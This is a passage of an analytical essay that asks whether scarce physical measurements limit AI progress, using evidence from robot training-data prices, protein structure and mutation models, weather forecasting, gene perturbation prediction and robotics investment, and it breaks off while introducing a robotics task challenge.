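The number of collection centres suggests that volume has risen. Hindustan Times' *China will struggle to make money from humanoid robots* counts 53 in China, most of them built in the past two years, with another 34 planned or under construction. Since the cost has also fallen, it looks as though data has become easier to supply, rather than that demand has dropped. But much of the money is public. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* reports that data collection brought in about 45% of the revenue from the humanoid maker Leju's main robot line, with buyers including municipal development companies. Local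 governments may be buying robots to support an industry, regardless of how much the data is worth.

### When cheaper hours are worth less

Suppose an hour of video used to cost $8 and replaced 0.1 robot hours, so replacing one robot hour cost $80. If the price of video has since fallen by more than two-thirds, to $2.50, but each new hour replaces only 0.03 robot hours, replacing one robot hour now costs about $83, slightly more than before.

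There are several reasons to expect this to happen, at least in part. Michael Cho, who runs a company that makes cameras for egocentric video, says that recordings of an assembly line contain little new information after a few days. Buyers also worry that sellers are passing off duplicates as exclusive data. And Albert Causo of Hand Plus Robotics argues that an hour of raw video may contain five usable minutes or fewer, because a robot uses sight mostly to locate an object, work out how to approach it and check whether the task is finished. If five minutes of each hour are usable, instead of Objectways' half, the formula gives 1,800 yuan per usable hour when rejection comes first. But Causo's standard is much stricter, since he asks what a robot can learn from the video, while Objectways asks whether the hands are in view.

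Chen's expert says buyers would buy egocentric data without hesitation if it cost as little as water, 5 to 10 yuan a unit. If a unit is an hour, that is about 1% of the price of a teleoperated hour. He was probably exaggerating, but buyers do not seem at all sure that an hour of video is worth several hundred yuan.

Real prices also change the break-even exchange rate. If an hour recorded without a robot costs 200 yuan and an hour of teleoperation costs 750, each hour without a robot has to replace about 0.27 robot hours to be worth buying. That is more than twice the 0.125 implied by Park and colleagues' assumption that robot data costs eight times as much. Across both price ranges, the break-even rate runs from 0.1 to 0.6. Processing makes up much of the price of data recorded without a robot. A developer with good software could buy raw video for a few dollars an hour, and each hour would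 then need to replace far less robot time.

The cost of each percentage point of improvement might be a better measure than the price of an hour of data alone. 易 reports that GR00T 2's average progress on 72 tasks rose from 50% to 70% as NVIDIA went from using none of the egocentric video to using all of it. If the video cost 80 million yuan, each percentage point cost 4 million. With the same figure for teleoperation, a reader could tell which kind of data was the better buy for that model.

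The price gap between plain video and recordings that include touch is also worth following. Agarwal says buyers accept imperfect video, at a discount, because better data isn't available. They have also started to ask for gloves, wrist cameras and depth sensors. If models learn to infer force from video, buyers should stop paying extra for recordings that include it. A premium that stays high while plain video becomes nearly free would support Brooks's argument that robots need data on touch.

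### The data needed for each new task

The cost of adding a task avoids many of these problems. If a company needs $n$ successful demonstrations that last $t$ hours each, and a usable hour costs $C$, the cost is

$$n\,t\,C + F$$

where $F$ covers everything that doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations, such as building the scene, setting up the robot and testing the result. A more expensive hour can still lead to a cheaper task if the company needs fewer of them.

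Fixed costs may make up most of the total. Tech Times' *The Data Drought* (2026) reports that a company trying out a robot needs 300 to 1,200 demonstrations and a data budget of at least $50,000 to $150,000. At Robotics Center's price of $118 an hour, recording 1,200 demonstrations would cost about $2,400 if each took one minute and less than $12,000 if each took five. Either the other work costs more than ten times as much as the recording, or the hourly price leaves out a great deal.

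Claims about the number of demonstrations vary just as widely. The manager of a Beijing training centre says in The Standard's *China’s embodied AI boom fuels demand for human-collected training data* that one basic skill takes thousands of sets of data. Robotics Center says that a pretrained VLA does better with 200 to 500 demonstrations than a policy trained from scratch with more than 1,000. Generalist AI reports using about an hour of robot data per task, and DYNA-2 and EgoScale report results with even less, only a few examples. Some of the difference comes from measuring data in different units. If the Beijing centre's sets were as short as AgiBot's, 3,000 of them would total nine hours.

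The rest is hard to compare, because each company chooses its own tasks and standard of success. A robot that folds one shirt on one table needs less data than a robot that folds any shirt in any home. In *How to avoid the teleoperation trap in robotics development*, Rudin (2026) complains that the industry counts hours and demonstrations because they are easy to count, although neither measures whether a robot can handle something new. He thinks companies should have to show that their need for human demonstrations is shrinking. Rudin runs a company that trains robots in simulation, so he would gain if customers stopped trusting teleoperation, but his test is fair for his own methods too.

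The total must also include the cost of pretraining. Suppose that pretraining video costs 80 million yuan and saves 50 hours of teleoperation on every later task. At 750 yuan an hour, that saves 37,500 yuan per task, so the video pays for itself only after about 2,100 tasks. A company with a few products would do better to collect robot data, while a company that sells a general model to thousands of customers should buy the video. The data needed per task can therefore fall to almost nothing while the total amount of new physical data keeps growing.

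A usable series would report the robot hours needed to reach 95% success on the same 20 new tasks every year, at least half involving difficult contact. It would count failed takes and any matched human recordings, and list the new physical data used in pretraining. No company publishes anything like this. The thresholds below are again judgement calls, for changes between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028.

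| Series | Would favour the substitution view | Would favour the data-wall view |
|---|---|---|
| Median robot hours for each new task | Falls by at least 90%, while the stock of new physical recordings no more than doubles | Falls by less than half, or falls further only where developers add at least ten times as many physical recordings |
| Price of a teleoperated hour, for the same contact-heavy tasks | Falls by at least half while buyers also purchase fewer hours | Stays within a quarter of its 2026 level, or rises, while purchases at least double |

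Robotics companies already have most of the numbers for the first row in their records. For the second row, two or three large buyers would have to disclose what they pay and how many hours they accept.

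## Scientific models that improve without new experiments

A robotics company can get more data by paying an operator for another hour of recording, while a biologist may have to spend months growing crystals to get one more protein structure. On the data-wall view, scarce measurements are holding back AI for science, so models should level off when the stock of measurements stops growing. On the substitution view, models should keep improving anyway through better methods, calculation or more compute.

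### Holding the measurements fixed

The *fixed-data test* takes an older and a newer model that both learned from measurements made before the same cut-off date, and compares them on measurements made later. Let $A(m,d)$ be the accuracy of method $m$ after training on measurements $d$. The progress from an old model to a new one then splits into two parts:

$$A(m_2,d_2)-A(m_1,d_1)=\underbrace{A(m_2,d_1)-A(m_1,d_1)}_{\text{better methods}}+\underbrace{A(m_2,d_2)-A(m_2,d_1)}_{\text{new measurements}}$$

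Suppose an old model scores 40%, a new method trained on the same measurements scores 55%, and the new method scores 60% when trained on new measurements as well. The better method then accounts for 15 of the 20 points gained. Developers usually publish only the 60%, because few want to retrain a new model on old data. Protein structure prediction is an exception. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs trained AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, on structures available by 30 September 2021, and several later developers used the same cutoff date.

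A large gain from methods supports the substitution view, but measurements could still be the binding constraint, because the next thousand might be worth even more. Only the second part of the sum can show whether they are.

For this test, a new experiment is any measurement the model hasn't been trained on before, including one that a drug company made twenty years ago and has only now licensed to a developer. Simulations and other models' predictions don't count, even if they add millions of training examples, because their value as substitutes for experiments is in dispute.

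Protein sequences are a harder case because reading one is itself a measurement, though a much cheaper one than solving a structure. *Calpha* (2026) compares its language model for predicting protein structures with OpenDDE, which could look up related proteins in a sequence database with no cut-off date. A model can therefore have a 2021 cut-off for structures and still benefit from sequences that nobody had read by then. A structure can also end up in both the training and test sets if the developer selects by date of deposit and the tester by date of release. This could happen to a structure deposited in August 2021 and released the following January.

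False gains more often come from test cases that are newer than the training data but closely resemble it. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, found that 75% of the ligands (small molecules that bind to a protein) in their set of newer structures scored above 50 on a 0-to-100 scale of similarity to something in the training data. Suppose an old model gets 80% of such familiar cases right and 25% of the rest, while a new one gets 92% and 25%. The overall score rises from 66% to 75%, although the new model is no better on unfamiliar cases. Grouping the test cases by similarity and scoring each group separately would reveal this.

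### A model that learned from its own predictions

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Since the 1990s, researchers have judged predictions of these shapes in a competition called CASP. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that entrants predict structures that laboratories have not yet released, so CASP is close to a fixed-data test. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 was far more accurate than any earlier system.

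Part of its training used no measured structures at all. Jumper and colleagues described the procedure in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021):

1. They trained a model on measured structures from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive.
2. The model predicted structures for about 350,000 sequences whose structures nobody had measured.
3. They kept the predictions in which the model was most confident.
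4. They trained a new copy from scratch, drawing about three-quarters of its examples from these predictions and the rest from the PDB.

A model can learn from its own output. Researchers trained a new copy of a protein model to reproduce the first model's answers with parts of the protein or of the supporting evidence removed. This training covered a much wider range of proteins than the PDB contains. Accuracy was lower when the researchers left this step out.

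The predictions were good enough to learn from because of a regularity in evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often favours a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that change together across many related proteins are probably close together. Škrinjar and colleagues credit much of AlphaFold 2's success to such signals from billions of sequenced proteins, and note that it does worse on proteins with no known relatives. A huge stock of cheap sequence data thus replaced many expensive measurements of protein structure.

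ByteDance has since applied the idea at a much larger scale. *SeedFold* (2025) describes a model trained on 180,540 measured structures from before the 2021 cut-off and 26.4 million structures predicted by AlphaFold 2. The model beats AlphaFold 3 on most protein tasks in the FoldBench benchmark. The developers also made the network up to four times as wide, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the predicted structures. They still drew half of the training examples from the measured structures, so the model trained on each of those about 146 times as often as on each predicted one.

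### Proteins bound to drug-like molecules

Evolution helps much less with drugs, because a molecule from a chemist's catalogue has not mutated alongside the protein. Drugs can therefore show how models with much the same designs, and the same archive and cut-off, perform without this evolutionary pattern.

Škrinjar and colleagues built the benchmark Runs N' Poses from 2,600 protein–ligand complexes released after September 2021, and used it to test AlphaFold 3 and three similar models, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1. They scored each complex by how closely its nearest training example matched the protein's pocket and the ligand's position in that pocket. A prediction succeeded if the ligand's atoms were on average within 2 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their measured positions and the ligand's distances to the surrounding protein were also right.

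All four models did well on familiar complexes and much worse on unfamiliar ones. When a good match existed, a crude method that copied the ligand's position from the most similar training example did nearly as well as AlphaFold 3. This problem was hard to see on PoseBusters, a benchmark that developers often quote, because 87% of its complexes score above 50 for similarity to the training data.

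Newer open models have not clearly done better. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) compares four models on 90 ligands from the least familiar group and tests SoupFold, a method that combines internal representations.

| Model | Success of the top-ranked prediction | With SoupFold |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 28.9% | not tested |
| ESMFold2 | 27.8% | 28.9% |
| Protenix | 21.1% | 25.6% |
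| OpenDDE | 15.6% | 24.4% |

Each ligand accounts for 1.1 percentage points, so the largest gain, OpenDDE's, is eight ligands. Averaged over all 25 attempts per ligand, the three improved models and AlphaFold 3 each succeed about 25% of the time. SoupFold brings weak models up to the level of the strongest but not past it. This is consistent with a limit set by the training structures, although three models are too few to establish one. *BioEmu2* (Gastegger, Foster and colleagues, 2026) also reports performance comparable to that of other strong open models with similar cut-offs.

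*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* reports more favourable results for one viral protein, Mac1. It checks predictions against 489 structures of the protein. AlphaFold 3 put the ligand in the right part of the site in 92% of cases, compared with 80% for a conventional physics-based docking program. The standard was loose, since the centre of the ligand only had to be within 2.5 ångströms of its position in the known structure. But the result suggests that the models can be useful on a well-studied target even though they perform poorly on unfamiliar complexes in general.

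### Whether more structures would have helped

Boltz-2 is an unplanned test of whether new measurements improve a model, because its developers trained it on structures released up to June 2023, over 25,000 more entries than Boltz-1 had. Škrinjar and colleagues compared the two models on complexes released after that date and found no clear improvement when the complexes were equally similar to the training data. *Molecular docking versus co-folding for protein–peptide pose prediction* reports a similar pattern for short protein fragments. Boltz-2 did best on a test set that overlapped with its training data, but slightly worse than AlphaFold 3 and an older AlphaFold model on an independent one.

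The new data didn't help in the comparison by similarity, but this doesn't necessarily count against the data-wall view, because the comparison leaves out the main way new structures help. Once a laboratory has solved a complex, similar complexes move from the unfamiliar group to the familiar one, where the models do well. Škrinjar and colleagues saw this movement when they used the later cut-off, and they found higher success on ligands with more than 100 close relatives in the training data. The shortage seems to be one of coverage, so 25,000 entries on much the same subjects do little to relieve it.

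Two companies claim large gains without new laboratory data. *Pearl* (Dobles, Jovic and colleagues, 2025), a report from Genesis Molecular AI, describes a model trained on public structures from before October 2021 and on complexes that physics software generated from those structures. On Runs N' Poses, Pearl produced an accurate and physically possible position in 85.2% of cases, compared with 74.4% for AlphaFold 3. On 111 of the company's own unpublished structures, it reached 62.0%, compared with 36.6% for Boltz-1x, a version of Boltz-1 with added physical checks. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, success rose steadily as the developers increased the proportion of generated complexes in its training data, drawn from a pool of 582,065 covering 910 proteins.

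This is the best evidence for substitution in drug-like molecules, but the company ran the tests itself, and the scores count a case as a success if any of five attempts is right. A model with a 40% chance of getting each independent attempt right would score 92%. A user doesn't know which attempt is right, and Dobles and colleagues acknowledge that the top-ranked attempt is often no better than a random one. They also acknowledge that Pearl still sometimes repeats positions memorised from its training data.

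Isomorphic Labs (2026) made a bolder claim in February, announcing that its drug design engine, IsoDDE, more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the least familiar group in Runs N' Poses. This claim is harder to check because the company has not disclosed how IsoDDE does it. According to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, the company's data strategy covers public data, synthetic data and data it tries to license. Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals pointed out that outsiders can't tell how much private structures contributed. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubts that they were essential, because his team is still finding gains in public data. If he is right, IsoDDE is strong evidence for the substitution view. But outsiders can't apply the fixed-data test to IsoDDE without its training data.

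### Larger protein language models

A *protein language model* learns from sequences much as a text model learns from sentences, by predicting missing or following amino acids. Researchers can then use it to guess whether a mutation will damage a protein. The usual score is

$$\log p(\text{mutant})-\log p(\text{original})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives each version. A mutation that evolution has rarely tolerated should get a low score.

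ProteinGym, a public benchmark, compares such scores with the results of more than 200 laboratory experiments, each of which measured the effects of many mutations in one protein. It reports a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the mutations in the correct order and about 0 if the order is random. The models don't train on these laboratory results, so comparing models of different sizes trained on the same sequences can show the effect of size alone. Meta's ESM-2 family allows this comparison because Meta trained every size on the same collection. These are its scores on ProteinGym's leaderboard.

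| Parameters in ESM-2 | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 35 million | 0.32 |
| 150 million | 0.39 |
| 650 million | 0.41 |
| 3 billion | 0.41 |
| 15 billion | 0.40 |

Increasing model size helps up to 650 million parameters but not beyond that. *ProGen2* (2022) had already reported that performance in a family of models with a different design peaked at 764 million parameters and then declined.

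The larger models do predict natural sequences better, which is what they were trained to do. But a sequence can be common in the training data for reasons other than how well the protein works. Biologists have sequenced some branches of life far more than others, and a large model learns that bias too. *ProGen2* does give some evidence that larger models do better on proteins far from any natural sequence. In ordinary language models, too, lower training error often fails to carry over to other tasks. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) cites an analysis in which only 39% of 46 tasks improved predictably with scale.

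Other methods raise the ProteinGym score without new measurements. ProSST reaches about 0.51 with only about 110 million parameters, but it also takes a protein's structure as input. That structure can be a prediction from AlphaFold 2, so one model's output can serve as another's data. *Protein Language Model Zero-Shot Fitness Predictions are Improved by Inference-only Dropout* (2025) improves the score by randomly switching off parts of a trained model while it makes predictions. These results favour the part of the substitution view that relies on better methods, and count against the idea that compute alone will be enough.

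### Weather models and the same forty years

Weather forecasting has the cleanest fixed data record. ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), is a *reanalysis*, meaning it uses a physical model of the atmosphere to combine decades of observations into a consistent hourly picture of the globe. Most researchers use the version that divides the globe into cells a quarter of a degree wide.

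Google DeepMind trained GraphCast and its successor, GenCast, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2018, according to *MAUSAM* (2025), a comparison of weather models during the South Asian monsoon. GraphCast makes a single forecast, while GenCast produces many possible ones. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) describes GenCast as the first machine-learning model of that kind to beat ECMWF's ensemble of physical forecasts at high resolution. The new ability therefore came from the same forty years of data. That paper's comparison of GenCast with a newer model, FGN, is harder to interpret because the operational version of GenCast had also learned from more recent data.

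*On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a controlled experiment. The researchers trained a plain, general-purpose network on data from 1979 to 2016 and tested it on data from 2020. With 204 million parameters, it matched GraphCast after about six hours of training on 32 processors. GraphCast took about four weeks on 32 comparable processors, and the researchers estimate that it used around 17 times as much compute.

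They also measured how the best model size, $N$, and the best number of training samples, $S$, grow with compute, $C$:

$$N\propto C^{0.584},\qquad S\propto C^{0.431}$$

With ten times as much compute, the model should be 3.8 times as large and train on 2.7 times as many samples. But the training years contain only about 333,000 hourly samples, and only one new sample becomes available each hour. Once a model has trained on all of them, further training has to repeat samples.

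Repeating the same data helped only up to a point. The researchers trained two larger models, with 385 million and 1.24 billion parameters, on about 6 and 14 passes through the record. Both ended with a larger error than the trend predicted. The researchers think the models had started to memorise the record, and stronger measures against memorisation didn't bring the larger one back to the trend. The weather results support the substitution view over a wide range of compute, but show a limit at the top of that range.

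The limit might lie partly in the design of the model or the task. Subramanian and colleagues report that a study from the previous month, *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026), found clear scaling in some designs but not in others. *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data* (2026) points out that their network learned to predict a single step, whereas a real forecast chains many steps. However, their forecasts up to ten days ahead also showed signs of levelling off.

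This success depends heavily on physical simulation. A physical model fills the gaps between weather stations in ERA5, and another usually prepares the starting conditions for each forecast. The forecasting models were therefore trained on observations that a physical model had already cleaned and completed. ERA5 still contains errors, and *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (2026) describes one that a model trained on ERA5 helped to expose. A forecast that agrees with ERA5 may share such errors, so tests against direct observations are more informative.

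### How cells respond to changes in their genes

Biologists can switch a gene off or increase its activity and then measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. There are too many combinations of genes, cell types and conditions to test, so a model that predicted the results would replace many experiments. Several groups trained large models on measurements of millions of unaltered cells, hoping the models would learn enough from them to predict the results of untested combinations.

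Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested that hope in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (2025). They compared five such models and two other deep networks with methods simple enough to work out by hand. For a pair of genes, $A$ and $B$, the simple prediction was just the sum of the two separate effects:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{AB}=\Delta_A+\Delta_B$$

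None of the deep models did better than this. In tests on single genes that were not altered in the training data, none consistently beat a linear model or the average effect of the alterations in that data.

The researchers also gave the linear model features learned either from the large collections of unaltered cells or from gene-altering experiments on a different type of cell. The features from unaltered cells helped only a little, although that data was cheaper and much more plentiful. The features from gene-altering experiments produced the best predictions in the comparison.

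Later work has mostly repeated the finding. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) lists broader benchmarks with the same result, and in *The Delta Gap* (2026) a simple linear method again beats every deep model tested on a large public screen. But researchers still dispute the finding. One reply, cited in *AmbiModBench* (2026), is titled *Deep learning-based genetic perturbation models do outperform uninformative baselines on well-calibrated metrics* (2025).

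The choice of metric matters because altered cells have much in common. If nearly every alteration stresses a cell and raises expression of the same genes, a method that always predicts the average response gets a high score without distinguishing between genes. Systema, an evaluation method listed in *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026), is designed to separate this shared response from the effects specific to each gene.

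*The Delta Gap* also suggests that existing measurements contain useful information that the models miss. One method predicts the effect of a new alteration by finding the most similar ones in the training data and copying their effects. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.21 with the measured changes, compared with 0.59 when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the matches. A real method can't use the answers, and some of those matches will fit only by chance, but a better way of choosing matches could still improve the predictions substantially without another experiment.

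Prediction in a new type of cell is a harder and more useful test. According to *How Far Can Linear Go?*, only two of the deep models it reviews, State and TxPert, had been tested on cell lines left out of training. The 2026 edition of the Virtual Cell Challenge, a public competition, focuses on this kind of prediction. A clear win there by a model trained only on existing screens would be the first strong evidence for substitution in this field.

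### Whether a trusted simulator explains the pattern

These cases suggest that other data can replace measurements only where there is a trusted simulator or a strong regularity.

| Field | Simulator or regularity | What happened with measurements fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | Related sequences reveal which parts touch | Large gains |
| Proteins with drug-like molecules | Physics that works only under good conditions | Little gain in open models on unfamiliar cases, larger gains claimed by companies |
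| Effects of mutations | Evolution removes harmful changes | Size stopped helping, but other methods still do |
| Weather | Well-tested equations | Large gains, then signs of a limit |
| Cells with altered genes | No accurate simulator | Little or no gain over simple methods |

The drug-like molecules are the best check on this explanation, because the quality of the physics varies within that field. When Škrinjar and colleagues gave a docking program the exact shape that the protein takes around the ligand, it did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar complexes. When they gave it AlphaFold 3's predicted shape instead, it did worse on the unfamiliar ones. *Pyrite* (2026) reports that a standard physics-based energy score barely beat chance at ranking the positions proposed by three public models. The simulator is therefore trustworthy for one part of the problem and poor at another,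 so the explanation predicts middling results.

Models of protein movement have also improved without new experiments. *Molecular dynamics* calculates how every atom moves from the forces on it, which is slow but fairly reliable. Gastegger and colleagues trained BioEmu2 on a large set of these simulations, and it reproduced how often molecules take each of their main shapes far better than two models that had not learned from simulation. Its typical error was about 1 kilocalorie per mole, enough at room temperature to misestimate how common a shape is by a factor of about five. Its predecessor still did better on single proteins, which the researchers think is because they had also trained it on measured protein stabilities. This resembles the grip-force model, where training on easily obtained data removes most of the error and adding a little data that is harder to obtain removes more.

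In materials science, the simulator's own error limits how much models can improve without new experiments. Developers train most models of new materials on calculations that use *density functional theory*, an approximate way of solving the equations of quantum mechanics for a crystal. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant et al., 2023) describes a model, GNoME, that agrees with such calculations to within 0.011 electronvolts (eV) per atom. But *The Open Quantum Materials Database (OQMD)* (Kirklin et al., 2015) compared calculated energies of formation with 1,670 measured ones and found an average difference of 0.096 eV per atom, nearly nine times as much. More calculations of the same kind can't teach a model to correct an error that they all share. Even finding the size of that error may require better measurements, since laboratories that measured the same material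 disagreed by 0.082 eV per atom on average.

This explanation calls for caution, because a "strong regularity" is easy to find after a model has succeeded. Evolution should count as one for mutations too, yet larger language models stopped gaining from it. Most of the table also fits a rival explanation, that substitution may work where people have already made many measurements. Each hourly sample in the weather study holds about 74 million numbers, and the PDB took decades to build, while screens of altered genes cover only a few cell types well. If so, methods make a large stock of data more useful but can't replace it, which is closer to the data-wall view.

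Robot walking can separate the two explanations because it has a good simulator but few real recordings. Robots trained in simulation walk well, which favours the simulator explanation and suggests that handling objects will stay difficult until engineers can simulate contact much better.

### What laboratories are being built to supply

Developers are spending money to get more data, which would make little sense if they thought existing measurements were enough. In September 2025 the startup Periodic Labs announced $300 million in funding to build laboratories where robots make and test materials and AI models learn from the results. The OpenBind consortium plans to determine protein–ligand structures on a large scale, choosing its targets deliberately. Isomorphic Labs is trying to license data. It has also built versions of IsoDDE that include other data sources, which it uses with its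 partners.

But a drug or materials company needs a laboratory even if its model needs no more training data, because it has to check that the proposed molecule or material works. A better model proposes more candidates worth checking, so spending on laboratories could rise whether or not data is scarce. The spending alone is therefore weak evidence of a shortage, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1. It is stronger evidence when the measurements have no commercial use except as data, as when a company pays to record failed syntheses or to measure proteins that no one wants to target with a drug. OpenBind comes closer to this than most projects, since its purpose is to produce data for others to train on.

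Automation doesn't guarantee usable data either. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023) reported that a robotic laboratory in Berkeley had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) re-examined the results and concluded that none of the materials was new. It attributed the mistake partly to unreliable software for identifying materials from X-ray patterns. At 58 targets in 17 days, one such laboratory would also take about 300 years to attempt the 381,000 stable materials that GNoME proposed.

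If a large set of new protein–ligand structures were released, a developer could run an experiment that has not yet been done: train one model twice, with and without the new structures, and test both versions on the same later complexes. Both tests should keep the similarity groups based on the 2021 cut-off, because updating the groups would hide the benefit of better coverage. A gain of 15 percentage points or more on the least familiar group would support the data-wall view. The substitution view would be supported if, by the end of 2028, an independent test found that a model trained only on pre-October 2021 structures and synthetic data got half of that group right with its top-ranked prediction. Both thresholds are judgement calls, but AlphaFold 3's 29% is low enough that either result is possible.

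## Investment that rises while results stall

Investors have put far more money into robotics since 2024 than before, and so far there is little sign that robots have stopped improving. If they did stop despite the investment, a shortage of physical data would be a natural explanation, because companies can buy chips and hire engineers much faster than they can collect years of varied physical recordings. But several other shortages could also hold robots back.

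### What counts as a stall

A *stall* is a period, set in advance, in which inputs rise while results on a fixed set of tasks do not. The tasks have to stay fixed because companies move on to harder ones as their robots improve. For example, Physical Intelligence reports 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts, but an average of about 52% on a harder set of tasks from December 2025. Comparing only those two numbers could make it look as if the robots had got worse.

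A fair comparison would set funding in one year against results a year or two later, because money takes time to affect results. Physical Intelligence, for example, closed a $600 million funding round on 20 November 2025 and published the 52% figure on 22 December, so the round can't have contributed much to that figure.

Small tests can also make steady progress look like a stall. Suppose a robot attempts 15 tasks ten times each and succeeds about half the time. If the same robot took the test twice, luck alone could make the two success rates differ by up to about

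$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{150}} \approx 0.11$$

or 11 percentage points. Ma and colleagues found that ten times as much human video added about nine points in scenes with new backgrounds, so doubling the video would add only 2.7. To detect a gain that small, a laboratory would need about 2,600 trials in each test. With 150 trials, it would have to increase the video about eighteenfold before it could tell healthy progress from none.

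### How fast the inputs are growing

Venture funding for robotics worldwide rose from $13.7 billion in 2024 to $27.7 billion in 2025, according to *Q4 2025 Robotics & Physical AI VC Trends* (Javaheri, 2026), a report from the financial data company PitchBook. Much of that money has little to do with teaching robots to use their hands. Defence companies, most of them drone makers, received $8 billion, and growth in their funding accounts for about a third of the overall increase. Robotics software and AI, the category that includes Physical Intelligence, received $3.4 billion.

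Only partial counts exist for 2026. Chinese companies that build AI for robots and other machines raised $13.8 billion in the first half of the year, according to Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion* (2026). That is about half of PitchBook's worldwide total for all of 2025, though the two sources probably define the field differently. Tech.eu's *Robotics funding in H1 2026* (2026) reports that European robotics companies raised €1.6 billion in the same six months, 2.7 times as much as a year earlier. Ten funding rounds supplied 95% of that money, so one or two large deals can change the trend.

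| Input | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture funding for robotics, worldwide | $13.7 billion | $27.7 billion | $13.8 billion in China alone, January to June |
| A leading company's dataset | 10,000 hours (π0) | 270,000 hours (GEN-0) | 1 million hours (DYNA-2) |
| Training compute of leading manipulation models, on Epoch AI's trend line in January | $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ operations | $1.0 \times 10^{24}$ operations | Not yet estimated |

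The dataset row rises a hundredfold in under two years, doubling about every three months. Potter cites an estimate that language datasets have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. But the kind of data in the robotics row changes from robot recordings to recordings largely from wearable devices to human video. The largest datasets also aren't typical. Sawtell-Rickson notes that the robotics company Figure trained one part of its system on 1,000 hours of data.

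### Why robot models use so little compute

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, found that the largest manipulation models typically use about 1% of the training compute of frontier models in other fields. Training on robot data probably accounts for even less, because Epoch's estimates seem to include the compute used to train any underlying language model. For example, its estimate for PaLM-SayCan, a 2022 robot system built on the language model PaLM, is the same as its estimate for PaLM itself.

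*Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a research agenda for AI safety, cites this finding and then states that "the binding constraint appears to be data". Part of that inference is sound. If chips were the binding constraint, a company with hundreds of millions of dollars could rent many more of them and get better robots. Companies haven't done so, which suggests that they expect little benefit.

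A shortage of data is one possible reason. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token. Suppose a developer trains a model with 7 billion parameters on half a million hours of recordings, at ten frames a second and 256 tokens a frame. One pass through the data then takes

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times (4.6 \times 10^{12}) \approx 2 \times 10^{23}$$

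operations. That is about 0.04% of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, a language model from July 2025. To use as much compute as Grok 4, the developer would need about 2,600 times as much data, a far larger model or a great many passes through the same recordings.

But developers also have reasons other than data to keep their models small. A robot has to choose its movements many times a second, and a very large model may be too slow. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) argues that small vision-language models are already good enough for the jobs robots need them to do, such as understanding commands.

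Low compute use is therefore good evidence against a shortage of chips, but it doesn't show that a shortage of data is the cause, since other explanations remain. A better test would be to train much larger models on the same recordings. In Generalist AI's comparison, at least, only the larger models kept improving, so the existing data could support more compute.

### What robots could do in February 2026

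*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, provides the best baseline for results. It rates 14 tasks by what the most capable autonomous robot of any shape could do.

| Category | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Robots have shown individual skills, with severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
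| Validated in the lab | Robots have most of the skills and are reasonably reliable in controlled settings | Sorting packages, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do real work in a limited area or role | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially and meet quality and safety standards | Picking varied items in a warehouse, inspecting things underwater |

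Robots are in real use for all three navigation tasks, but for only one of the 11 object-handling tasks, warehouse picking. In interviews, roboticists put its reliability above 99%. The company can design the warehouse around the robot, and a person can step in when the robot fails.

Rivière and Denain call *transfer* the main bottleneck. In most demonstrations, engineers have trained the robot on particular objects in a particular place. That may be enough in a warehouse, but people don't want to retrain a home robot when they buy new pans. Laundry and tidying are the most encouraging household tasks because Physical Intelligence has shown robots doing both in unfamiliar homes with unfamiliar items.

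Tasks with more variation also seem to require more data. In one example from the report, a Google DeepMind robot trained on 2,000 demonstrations succeeded 70% of the time on an easy version of a shoe-lacing task. On a messier version, it succeeded only 40% of the time, even with 3,000 demonstrations.

If someone repeated the ratings in two years, a task moving up a category would be clear evidence of progress. An unchanged rating would be harder to interpret, because the categories are so broad that a robot could get much better at cleaning kitchens and still have "significant limits".

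### The Robot Olympics

*Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, a challenge that the roboticist Benjie Holson published in September 2025, is one of the best-known fixed sets of manipulation tasks. It has 15 tasks, with a bronze, a silver and a gold task in each of five groups: doors, laundry, tools, fingertip skills and wet work. A robot has to work autonomously and take no more than ten times as long as Holson did, and the video must be uncut and run at normal speed.

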